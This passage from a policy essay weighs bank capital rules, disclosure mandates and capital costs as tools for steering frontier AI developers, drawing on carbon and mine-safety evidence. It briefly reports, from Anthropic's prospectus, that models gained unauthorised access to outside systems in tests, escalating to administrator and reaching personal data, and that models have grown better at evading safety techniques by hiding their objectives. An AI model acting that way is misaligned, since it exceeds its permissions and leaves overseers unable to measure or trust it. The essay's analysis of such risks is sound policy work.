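In the version accepted by the *Journal of Finance*, Oehmke and Opp say their model can be applied wherever a capital regulator considers both credit risk and who gets credit. The displacement of marginal loans, borrowers' moves to other lenders and the credibility problem do not depend on features specific to carbon.

Harm is harder to measure for AI than for pollution. A power station's emissions can be measured in tonnes, and economists have estimated the damage from each tonne, though their estimates are disputed. There is no agreed figure for the harm that a data-centre loan causes. The same building can run a hospital's booking system in the morning and train a frontier model at night, and its use can change many times before the borrower repays. Oehmke and Opp think their main results would hold even if the supervisor had only a rough signal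 of which companies pollute, but for AI, a supervisor might have no useful signal when the loan is made.

Harm from AI may also not shrink in proportion to activity. Fossil-fuel companies that produce 5 percent less emit about 5 percent less, but developers with 5 percent less compute may train the same dangerous model a couple of weeks later.

*Climate change and the macroeconomics of bank capital regulation* (Giovanardi and Kaldorf, 2024), a discussion paper from Germany's central bank, estimates the effect in the carbon case with a model of a whole economy. In the model, raising the capital requirement on loans to fossil-energy companies from 8 to 12 percent, the equivalent of a 150 percent risk weight, increased the interest rate on those loans from 1.24 to 1.28 percent. That is a rise of 0.04 percentage points, compared with the 0.32 points that the simple arithmetic above would have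 predicted.

| Policy | Change in emissions |
|---|---|
| Requirement on fossil loans raised from 8% to 12% | −0.08% |
| The same, with a discount for companies that cut emissions | −2.72% |
| Carbon tax of $1 per tonne | −5.23% |

A one-dollar tax, far below what most climate economists recommend, did about 65 times as much as the higher requirement. The requirement made fossil companies slightly smaller but gave them no reason to run more cleanly. The model has no bond market, so leakage to bonds can't explain the weak result.

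In the second row, where a company's requirement depended on its own efforts to cut emissions, the effect was 34 times as large, but still only about half that of the one-dollar tax. An AI version might give a lower risk weight to data centres whose tenants pass an independent safety test. Supervisors would need a reliable test and a way to trace compute from the data centre to the developer. A government with both would already have most of what it needs to regulate safety directly, without going through banks.

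### How lending moved in 2026

Banks began restricting their AI lending without any new rule. In the spring, The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* summarised a Financial Times report that some large banks were reaching their internal limits on lending to one sector or borrower. JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG had spent months trying to spread a $38 billion package of loans for data centres tied to Oracle. Some banks reportedly tried to sell their loans to non-bank buyers at a discount.

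By July the problem had reached Asia. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported in *香港数据中心贷款出售案 凸显银行融资上限* (2026) that the French bank Crédit Agricole had reached its own cap on data-centre lending and was trying to sell about $19 million of a loan in Hong Kong. The asset manager Voya had also begun to limit its holdings tied to long-term AI infrastructure contracts. Yet borrowers worldwide had already raised $334.5 billion in bonds and loans for AI infrastructure that year, nearly twice the total for all of 2025. They might have raised more without the banks' limits, but the limits didn't stop the growth.

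A higher risk weight might not change lending by a bank at its internal limit, because the bank already turns away new loans whatever they would earn. Many banks are instead looking for ways to make room for new loans. One way is a risk transfer, in which the bank keeps the loan but pays investors, such as credit funds or insurers, to take part of the loss if the borrower defaults. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* reported in late November that JPMorgan and Citigroup were seeking such investors for AI loans, which would let the two banks lend more.

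A higher risk weight would make these transfers more attractive. In the example of the $1 billion loan, investors might charge $6 million a year to take on enough risk to halve the equity the bank needs. At a 100 percent weight, the transfer frees $50 million of equity and saves the bank $4 million a year, so it isn't worth buying. At 200 percent, it frees $100 million and saves $8 million, so the bank buys it. The higher weight then raises the bank's costs by $6 million a year instead of $8 million, and the loan rate by 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.8.

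Banks may also keep funding data centres indirectly, since they lend to private credit funds. If a supervisor raised the risk weight on direct loans to data centres, a bank could instead lend to a fund that lends to the same data centre. A rule meant to slow AI would have to cover both kinds of loan, and supervisors would have to trace them. Van Nieuwerburgh, citing the rating agency Moody's, reports that $660 billion of hyperscalers' $970 billion in lease commitments do not appear on their balance sheets, which makes this tracing hard.

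US regulators are moving in the opposite direction. In March, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) set out three proposals that would modestly reduce the total capital in the banking system. *Bank Capital Proposals Unveiled*, from CREFC, a trade body for property lenders, reports the regulators' estimates that requirements would fall by 2.4 percent for the largest banks, 3.0 percent for the next group and 7.8 percent for smaller ones.

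The effect on a data-centre loan would depend on how the lawyers had written it. Under the standard method, the weight on all corporate loans would fall from 100 to 95 percent, according to the law firm Chapman and Cutler. Under a separate method for the largest banks, Hogan Lovells' *Federal banking agencies issue long awaited Basel III endgame reproposal* says the weight on loans to companies with good credit ratings could drop from 100 to 65 percent, while the weight on some riskier property loans could rise to 150 percent. On the illustrative figures above, a loan to a hyperscaler could become 0.28 points cheaper if its weight fell to 65 percent, and a loan to a speculative builder could become 0.4 points more expensive if its weight rose to 150 percent.

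The proposals could also strengthen the link between banks and private funds. In *Basel III Endgame Evolution Strategic Implications for Alternative Asset Managers* (2026), Simpson Thacher expects the relief to help banks provide credit to such funds. Volkova (2026), in *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties*, reported a similar view from experts in September. Anyone who wants to tighten capital rules for the sake of AI safety would therefore have to reverse the current policy first.

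### When AI lending endangers the banks

A supervisor might want a higher risk weight on data-centre loans for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Place (2026) warned in *AI might be in its bubble phase. How exposed are banks?* that if AI investments fail to pay off, banks' losses could spread to the rest of the economy. Many data centres have a single tenant, and newer chips can make a building obsolete before its debt is due. A fall in demand for AI would hit most of these borrowers at once.

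If a fifth of a bank's data-centre loans default and the bank recovers half of what those borrowers owe, it loses $100 million for each $1 billion it has lent. That loss wipes out all the equity behind the loans if their risk weight is 100 percent, and half of it if the weight is 200 percent.

It is not yet clear whether the danger is large enough to justify a higher weight. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charge AI companies about the same margin as other borrowers (6.2 percentage points against 6.1), while share prices imply that AI companies will earn exceptional profits, so either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits. Aldasoro and colleagues still judge the overall risk to financial stability to be moderate, and Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to call it systemic. Some banks consider their ordinary methods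 sufficient. *How one bank is managing the risk that AI spending dries up* (Ni, 2026) reports that executives at Regions Financial, a US regional bank, told investors they were preparing for a slowdown in AI spending as they would for any other concentration of loans.

If data-centre loans are riskier than their weights imply, raising the weights is consistent with Tinbergen's rule, because the supervisor has one goal, safe banks, and is using the tool made for it. Slower AI would be a by-product. Giovanardi and Kaldorf's results suggest that the tool suits this goal much better than it suits cutting emissions. The same increase that cut emissions by 0.08 percent cut the yearly probability of bank failure from 0.7 to 0.2 percent. Under Mundell's principle, supervisors should therefore use capital requirements to keep banks safe.

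A higher risk weight might do little to slow AI even where the bank-safety case for it is strong. A supervisor concerned with losses would put the lowest weight on a data centre leased for twenty years to a profitable hyperscaler, and the highest on one with no tenant. Frontier models are more likely to come from the leased one. The two goals also call for opposite reactions to leakage. If every data-centre loan moved from banks to bond investors, a bank supervisor would be relieved, but someone trying to slow AI would have achieved nothing. Asking advocates of a higher weight about this scenario is a quick way to find out which goal they have.

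*Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks*, a proposal from the US research group AI Now Institute, calls on federal policymakers to keep pension funds and other important institutional investors out of speculative securities linked to data centres. It suggests measures including forced sales, stricter legal duties for fund managers and fuller reporting of exposures. Its stated aim is to protect savers from losses, and it should be judged on whether it would do so.

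The proposal would cover funding that bank capital rules miss, since pension funds are among the investors who buy data-centre debt when banks don't hold it, so it could usefully complement a higher risk weight. But if insurers or foreign investors bought the securities that pension funds sold, savers would be safer and the data centres would still be funded. To present the proposal as a way to slow AI, an advocate would need to know how much money pension funds supply and how much more the replacement buyers would charge.

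## Estimating what disclosure rules do

A disclosure rule gives people information and leaves them to act on it, so its effect on a frontier developer depends on who reads the information and what they can do about it. Investors can read a company's filings, but so can customers, employees, regulators and courts.

### How publication could change a developer's conduct

When investors sell a company's shares after a safety problem, they raise its cost of capital and hurt managers who are paid partly in shares. But if investors can't tell careful companies from careless ones and lower the share price of every AI company equally, no company has a reason to be more careful than its rivals.

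Customers and staff can react to a disclosure without owning shares. A hospital might cancel a contract, or an engineer might turn down a job. But they need a safer company to go to, and they have to care about the harm in question. A customer worried about leaked data may not be worried about biological weapons.

A report can also change a company's conduct before anyone outside reads it, because someone has to collect the figures and an executive has to approve them. In a 2023 study, Sorabh Tomar found that US industrial sites cut greenhouse gas emissions by 7.9 percent after a federal programme published their figures, apparently because managers compared their own sites with others. Managers can make this comparison only if every site calculates its figures the same way.

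Regulators and courts can use a filing as evidence of what a company knew and when, but only if some law already makes the conduct punishable. Because filings can become evidence, the company's lawyers also have a reason to write as little or as vaguely as possible.

### Why share prices may not reflect a catastrophe

Investors value disclosure that protects their own money. In 1964, Congress extended the reporting duties of exchange-listed companies to large companies whose shares traded elsewhere. In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen found that shares in the most affected companies gained about 3.5 percent more than expected in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply.

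Harm to outsiders is different because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance this year of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $1 billion, or 0.1 percent of the company's value, even if a court takes everything the company has. A $3 billion safety programme that removed the risk would therefore cost shareholders more than it saved them, even though it would prevent $10 billion of expected damage.

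Insurance could narrow this gap by making the company pay for the risk in advance. But Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026).

Share prices are even less informative about a catastrophe that would destroy the market itself. Suppose every asset becomes worthless with probability p. A share otherwise worth S then has an expected value of (1 − p)S, and a bond otherwise worth B has one of (1 − p)B. Their ratio is S/B whatever p is, so an investor who becomes more afraid of extinction gains nothing by moving from the share to the bond. This fear might affect interest rates, since people who expect no future have less reason to save, but that would not identify the company responsible.

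Large index funds are a partial exception, because they own shares in nearly every listed company. Suppose a fund owns 5 percent of the developer and 5 percent of every other listed company, and the accident would also reduce the value of those other companies by $4 trillion. The fund would lose $50 billion on the developer and $200 billion on the rest. Removing a 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss is worth $250 million to the fund, which is more than its $150 million share of the safety programme's cost. The fund should therefore support the programme, even though an investor who held only the developer's shares would not.

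The fund would have to influence a company by voting its shares, since selling them would not protect its other holdings. That would be hard at Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports the company's warning that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the governance terms as leaving the founders largely in control indefinitely through a special class of share.

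### Mine-safety records in financial reports

The best evidence that disclosure to investors can make people safer comes from American mines. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety violations, related legal actions and deaths in their regular reports. They must also file a separate notice, Form 8-K, whenever an inspector issues an "imminent danger order" for an especially serious breach. A government website already published the same records, so the law only put public information where investors were likely to look.

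Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners were subject to the disclosure rule with mines whose owners were not. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at the unaffected mines from the change at the affected ones. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as stricter inspections everywhere. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that safety citations fell by about 11 percent, injuries by 13 percent and productivity by 0.9 percent.

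Investors seem to have noticed. Mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when an imminent danger order appeared in an 8-K as when it appeared only on the website. The median share-price reaction to a citation was 1.4 percentage points worse when there was an 8-K. An earlier draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, estimated the average loss of company value after the disclosure of an imminent danger order at 0.39 percent. Even a small percentage can matter to a company that needs capital, since a developer selling $81 billion of shares would raise $1.1 billion less if a safety incident lowered the price by 1.4 percent.

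One weakness is that the law closely followed a disaster. Three months before Congress passed it, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Disasters change behaviour even without a new law. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that in the second year after one, accident rates at other mines in the same state fell by 18 to 80 percent, and productivity by 11 percent. Difference-in-differences removes this effect only if both groups of mines reacted alike. The mine that exploded belonged to a listed company, so other listed companies may have felt more pressure than private ones. In that case, the disaster caused some of the 13 percent.

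### Carbon reports and conflict minerals

A British rule produced a similar result for pollution. Since 2013, companies incorporated in the UK and listed on a main stock exchange have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Benedikt Downar and four colleagues, in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (2021), compared these companies with other European ones. Both groups had plants in the EU's emissions trading system, which already measured and published each plant's emissions. The companies covered by the rule cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, so any comparison with the Continent has to separate the effects of the two policies.

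Pollution cuts at listed companies can also overstate the benefit to the public. Ran Duchin, Janet Gao and Qiping Xu found that US companies under environmental pressure tend to sell polluting factories to owners who face less pressure, and that the factories pollute as much as before.

Dodd-Frank's rule on conflict minerals went much worse. Armed groups in eastern Congo were taking money from mines that produced tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which manufacturers use in electronics. The law required companies listed in the United States to investigate and report whether their products contained these minerals from Congo or its neighbours. Its supporters hoped that buyers would avoid mines that armed groups controlled and keep buying from the rest.

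In the first reports, filed in 2014, about two-thirds of companies could not determine which country their minerals came from, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Many buyers had already avoided the problem by leaving the region, and the Congolese government had suspended mining in the east for six months from September 2010. Miners lost their income, and armed groups lost the taxes they had collected from the miners.

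In *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017), Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim compared areas more and less exposed to the policy, before and after it began. They found that looting and violence against civilians increased, and they attribute this to armed groups that had lived off taxing mines and turned to robbery. Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt extended the analysis with later data. They found that in a territory with an average number of gold mines, the policy raised the incidence of battles by 44 percent and looting by 51 percent. Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea found that infant deaths near the regulated mines more than doubled, probably because families could no longer afford health care.

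Conditions improved somewhat at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in eastern Congo. By 2016, surveys by the Belgian research institute IPIS found that about four in five miners of these metals worked at sites with no reported armed groups. But many armed groups moved to gold, which is easier to smuggle. In 2024, the GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the region.

Mine owners and British companies knew exactly what they had to reduce, and could reduce it themselves with better roof supports or cleaner fuel. A phone maker had neither that knowledge nor that control. It faced real punishment for buying from a bad mine, and the cheapest way to avoid it was to stop buying from good mines too. For an AI disclosure rule, it is therefore important to ask how a developer could look better without becoming safer.

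### Whether AI has a countable harm

Some AI harms can be counted. In October 2026, Anthropic filed with the SEC its prospectus, the document a company must publish before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in it that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more passwords, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

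The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks. Imagine that two developers each have 40 incidents a year caused by their agents. The first developer reviews half of its agents' activity and reports 20 incidents. The second reviews a twentieth and reports two. Investors who compare these totals will punish the developer that is trying harder to find problems. The mine study avoided this problem because it measured citations per hour of inspection, as Woody notes in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, and government inspectors issued the citations. An AI rule would need a similar measure, such as incidents per 1,000 hours of agent activity that an outsider has reviewed.

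Frequent small incidents may also be a poor guide to rare large ones. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had wrongly taken its declining rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were under control. Precautions that prevent falls do little to prevent explosions. Similarly, a developer could halve the number of times its agents delete a customer's files without reducing the chance that a future system escapes human control.

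Developers can reduce some of these harms, for example by sealing off the computers on which they test dangerous skills. They know less about how to ensure that a model has the goals they intended. Unlike a mine roof, a model may also learn to appear safe during tests. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well they are aligned.

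An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects safety problems to affect shareholders through legal liability, regulation, security costs and lost customer trust. All of these could give developers a reason to be careful. But *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A company has less reason to spend money on preventing its own accidents if it passes on part of their cost and bears part of the cost of its rivals' accidents.

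### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophe

Anthropic's risk section ran to about 69,800 words. Mills gives 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 in Anthropic's filing, and 38 out of more than 250 in the filing from SpaceX, which owns the chatbot Grok. Investors can learn little from length, though. Quantinuum's section is about three times as long as Meta's, but that doesn't make a quantum computer three times as dangerous as Facebook. In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the finance professor Jay Ritter says that sprawling lists are common in such filings.

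In the most widely quoted sentence of its SEC filing, Anthropic reports concerns from people inside and outside the company that sufficiently advanced AI systems could, without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in full in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The sentence contains no probability, date or estimate of damage, and Anthropic attributes the concern to others instead of stating its own view. Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

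Anthropic's staff have been more specific elsewhere. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, but said the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Nolan reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. An investor could try to use figures like these, but the sentence that lawyers approved doesn't include any.

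The prospectus contains some information of the kind that worked for mines, including the four break-ins. Yet Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, observes that it presents harms as possible costs to Anthropic and leaves out their effects on everyone else. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to consider the public as well as its shareholders. Delaware law requires it to publish regular statements on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti finds that these describe effort more than results. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would explain, for example, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

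Other companies' warnings have mostly been about their own reputations. Gizmodo describes warnings that Grok could cause reputational damage and a backlash from users or advertisers. Microsoft told shareholders as early as 2018 that flawed algorithms or biased data could expose it to legal liability and harm its brand.

### Whether investors reacted

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, and the price closed that day at $97.17. The 17 percent rise is close to normal. By Ritter's count, US companies' shares have risen by nearly 20 percent on average on their first day of trading since 1980. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026) presents the rise as investors buying in spite of the warning. But the investment banks that set the $83 price had also read the risk section, so any discount for catastrophe could already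 have been in that price.

A proper test would compare the share price just before and just after investors learned something new, and subtract the change in similar companies' share prices. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when it filed the prospectus. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets on its value fell by about 4 percent, but in response to disappointing revenue. There is also no single date when investors learned of the safety warnings. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* shows that the press had already described a draft of the prospectus in late September, and Amodei had warned of extinction in public since at least 2023.

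So there is no good evidence either way on whether investors reacted to the warnings. The age of the warnings does not settle the question, because the mine records were old too. But each mine notice concerned a specific breach at one company on a known date, whereas Anthropic's main warning would apply equally well to all its competitors.

Better tests are now possible because researchers can measure how Anthropic's share price responds to a future safety incident. However, investors may not hear of the incident promptly. Since 2023, the SEC has required companies to report a material cyberattack on their own systems within four business days of deciding that it is material. This rule would not necessarily cover an incident in which a company's model breaks into somebody else's computers.

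The clearest reaction so far came from politicians. After the filing, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks needed more scrutiny before they became tied to public markets. Disclosure may therefore do more for AI safety by giving legislators evidence to quote than by changing companies' cost of capital.

### Vague warnings and legal liability

A company selling shares to the public is liable to buyers if its prospectus leaves out something important. Adding a warning takes almost no effort, so lawyers include every one they can think of, and a reader cannot easily tell which risks the company considers serious. Mowshowitz describes most of a prospectus as repetitive boilerplate.

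In a case about Facebook users' data, a US federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Anthropic avoided this by telling investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Requiring companies to separate what has happened from what might happen would improve AI disclosures and add little burden.

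Liability also gives companies a reason to avoid documenting risks. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A victim's lawyer could also use an internal estimate that a model had a 2 percent chance of causing the harm that later occurred. A company can avoid having to disclose such an estimate by never making one. If a rule required developers to publish their test results but not to run tests, some might run fewer.

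One remedy is to specify the tests and protect companies from liability for reporting the results honestly, while leaving them liable for the harm itself. In the US, the rule would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. In 2014, an appeals court struck down the part of the conflict-minerals rule that forced companies to state that their products had not been found "conflict free". Requiring companies to report how many incidents occurred would probably be easier to defend than requiring them to call their own models dangerous.

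### Measurements for the other tools

Even if investors ignored an AI disclosure, other policymakers could use the figures. Some basic information is missing for each of the tools examined so far.

| Purpose | Information that developers or their lenders could report |
|---|---|
| Setting a safety target | Capability scores of unreleased models; results of attempts to steal model weights |
| Estimating the effect of the policy rate | Share of spending that depends on new borrowing; how soon existing debt comes due |
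| Setting a risk weight on data-centre loans | Who rents the computers, and how much of the work is frontier training |
| Comparing developers' caution | Incidents per hour of independently reviewed activity |

A bank supervisor could at least use the information in the third row to distinguish loans that fund frontier training from loans that fund a hospital's booking system. A lender could ask for the same figures in the loan contract without waiting for a law.

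Not all of this should be public. A detailed account of how attackers nearly stole a model would help the next attackers, and competitors would study the training figures. The *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, provides for published risk reports with sensitive details removed, and the company aims to have outsiders review them. Another precedent is the confidential form on which large US hedge funds have reported their borrowing and holdings to the SEC since 2012, so that regulators can watch for dangers to the financial system. Confidential reports can contain much more detail, but they don't put companies under pressure from investors and customers. Safety reporting under an AI law, of the kind Anthropic (2026) proposed in June, could supply many of the same figures.

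Once a figure affects a company's costs, Goodhart's law applies. If a developer's landlord paid less interest when frontier training stayed below a fifth of the work, the developer would have a reason to label some of its training as customer service. The mine and carbon rules were believable because they relied on figures that a government body had collected or required someone independent to check. An AI rule that relied on companies' own counts would lack that safeguard.

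## Checking whether costlier capital makes developers less safe

A financial tool can fail by having too little effect or by making AI more dangerous. A developer that pays more for capital has to cut something. If it cuts testing before it cuts training, the public could end up worse off than if the government had done nothing.

Costlier capital could make developers less safe in four ways. A developer might spend less on safety, favour projects that pay off quickly, slow its safety research along with everything else, or fall behind a less careful rival. The best evidence on how companies behave when money is short comes from factories, airlines and polluters, not AI developers.

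### Saving money on safety

Companies are tempted to cut safety spending because the saving is immediate, while any accidents come later or not at all. US investigators blamed BP's Texas City refinery explosion partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

That example comes from *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), which matched government injury records for 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 US companies and compared each workplace with itself over time. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22 percent of its assets, injuries per hour worked were 5.6 percent higher the next year. Injuries did not predict later debt, so the accidents are less likely to have caused the borrowing.

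Cohn and Wardlaw then studied three events that changed the cash available to some companies but not others. A 2004 tax holiday gave a windfall to companies with foreign profits. The credit crunch of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies with large debts about to come due. Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil producers could spend on their other businesses. Injuries fell at companies that gained cash and rose at companies that lost it. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 percent.

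Each of these tests has a weakness. The oil test covers only 19 oil-producing companies, and in the credit crunch test, the most exposed companies already differed from the rest. But one hidden factor is unlikely to explain the same pattern in three unrelated events.

Airlines show a similar pattern. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) followed 35 large US carriers from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was 7.4 percent lower, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42 at 1980s rates. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so it is not simply due to some airlines having managers who are good at both profit and safety. The link came mostly from the smaller carriers in the sample, and the largest showed no clear effect.

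Pollution is closer to AI risk because most of the harm falls on outsiders. In *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Xu and Kim (2022) used US records of toxic releases from 1990 to 2014 to study three events that made it easier for companies to raise money, one of them the same tax holiday. Releases fell by 8 to 18 percent. They also found that companies spent more on clean-up in areas where regulators were strict and less where they were lax. In *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility*, Goetz (2018) found that factories released fewer toxic chemicals when a change in US monetary policy made it easier for their parent companies to raise money.

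Lenders can also add pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became more dangerous after a company broke the terms of a loan and its creditors gained more say. This matters for data-centre builders with large private loans, which often include such terms.

There is also evidence that a squeeze can make companies safer. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that a fast-growing company may have more accidents because its staff are new or overworked, as staff are likely to be in a race between AI developers. They also cite an older and smaller study in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that 133 US airlines studied from 1990 to 2007 were safest when their results were much better or much worse than usual. Accidents were most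 likely when profits were close to the airline's target. If AI companies behave the same way, a mild squeeze that leaves managers slightly short of a profit target could be more dangerous than a severe one.

To find out which effect is larger, an outsider would compare how much a developer cuts its safety budget and its other budgets after its funding falls. A 10 percent cut to every budget also reduces safety spending, but a 30 percent cut to safety alone would suggest that the developer is protecting its other work at the expense of safety.

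### Favouring quick returns

A company can become more dangerous without cutting its safety budget by changing which projects it chooses. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) studied this in companies that investors avoid because of their carbon emissions. Many of these investors hope that a higher cost of capital will push polluters to clean up.

Hartzmark and Shue ranked companies by emissions per dollar of revenue and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth, using data from 2002 to 2020. When the cost of capital rose by 1 percentage point, the high emitters emitted 6.2 more tons of greenhouse gases per $1 million of revenue over the next year. Emissions from the low emitters, many of them insurers and banks, hardly changed because these companies had little to emit. High emitters that came close to bankruptcy increased their emissions by 40 to 75 tons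 per $1 million of revenue.

Hartzmark and Shue explain this with a standard formula for the value of a project whose yearly income grows at a steady rate:

value = next year's income ÷ (cost of capital − growth rate)

A higher cost of capital lowers the value of every project, most of all those whose income comes late. Cleaner equipment is usually expensive at first and pays off slowly, so a polluter facing a higher cost of capital keeps its old equipment.

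The same formula applies to an AI developer choosing between two projects, illustrated here with invented numbers. One project sells more of an existing kind of model and earns $12 million every year. The other develops a kind of model that is easier to monitor, and earns $4.5 million next year and 5 percent more each year after that. At a cost of capital of 8 percent, both projects are worth $150 million. At 9 percent, the first is worth $133 million and the second $113 million, so the developer drops the safer project.

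But the most dangerous projects may also be slow to pay. A company that spends three years developing a much more capable model has to wait for income from it, and a higher cost of capital could push the company towards selling the models it already has. Hartzmark and Shue cite research by Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann showing that higher interest rates reduce research spending and venture capital investment. Whether costlier capital makes a developer more or less safe therefore depends on whether its slow-paying projects are mainly protective or mainly dangerous. The projects that developers cancel after their financing costs rise would be good evidence of which effect is larger.

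#### Evidence that starving polluters works

Hartzmark and Shue's figures show that the average high emitter already releases roughly 1,300 tons per $1 million of revenue, so the 6.2-ton effect they found is a small increase of about half a percent. If the same rise in the cost of capital shrank the company by more than half a percent, its total emissions would fall. Hartzmark and Shue accept that a large enough rise in the cost of capital would do this. They object to making production dirtier, and the effect they found was larger after five years than after one.

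Döttling and Lam (2024) found both effects in the closest test of the policy rate itself, *Monetary Policy, Carbon Transition Risk, and Firm Valuation*. They estimated that a quarter-point rise in the two-year US government bond yield cut companies' direct emissions by up to 2.5 percent after two years, mainly because the companies produced less. After three to four years, emissions per dollar of sales were slightly higher, probably because the companies had put off cleaner investments.

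Refusing to lend at all can have a much larger effect. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) studied banks that stopped or limited their lending to coal companies. These banks had provided about 60 percent of the industry's debt. Coal companies that had relied on them one standard deviation more heavily issued 20 percent less debt a year and found little money elsewhere to replace it. Their power plants were also more likely to close. Green and Vallee estimate that the policies prevented about one gigaton of emissions from 2015 to 2021, equal to the lifetime emissions of 20 million petrol cars.

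Lenders can also make a general tightening of credit fall hardest on the worst polluters. Using records of bank loans in the euro area, Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues found that when monetary policy tightens, banks cut lending to high emitters more than to low emitters, and increase the extra interest they charge for emissions. To do this, lenders need to know which borrowers cause the harm, but lenders to AI companies currently sort borrowers by their ability to repay.

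These results are less reassuring for AI than they seem, because a developer with less compute may still train the same model a little later. Shrinking the developer would then mostly delay the model, but if it also made the developer less cautious, that change could last.

### How close the comparison with AI developers is

Frontier developers resemble the companies that cut safety in several ways. The benefits of their safety work appear slowly and are hard to measure, and Cohn and Wardlaw expect spending of that kind to be vulnerable to cuts. Much of the harm from weaker safety would fall on outsiders. Xu and Kim found that money problems increase pollution more where enforcement and outside monitoring are weak, and people propose financial tools for AI because AI rules lag. Developers and their landlords have also begun to borrow heavily.

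The comparison is weaker for large companies. Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents at the largest airlines. *Can easing financial constraints reduce carbon emissions* reports that easier credit cut emissions at small and medium-sized French companies but had no significant effect at large ones. A developer owned by a hyperscaler, or one that has just sold shares for tens of billions of dollars, may be more like a large airline than a small one. The warning about costlier capital applies better to smaller developers and the weaker companies that build data centres for them.

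AI safety spending also goes to different things, largely salaries and compute. Cohn and Wardlaw found a stronger link between debt and injuries in industries that rely on buildings and machinery, where safety often means replacing worn parts. Some AI safety work helps sell the product, since business customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete files. A developer short of money would have reason to keep that work and cut research into dangers that no customer has yet experienced.

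### Slowing safety research too

Slowing all AI development gives people more time before a dangerous model arrives, but it also gives safety researchers less compute each month. Whether they gain depends on whether time or compute limits their work more.

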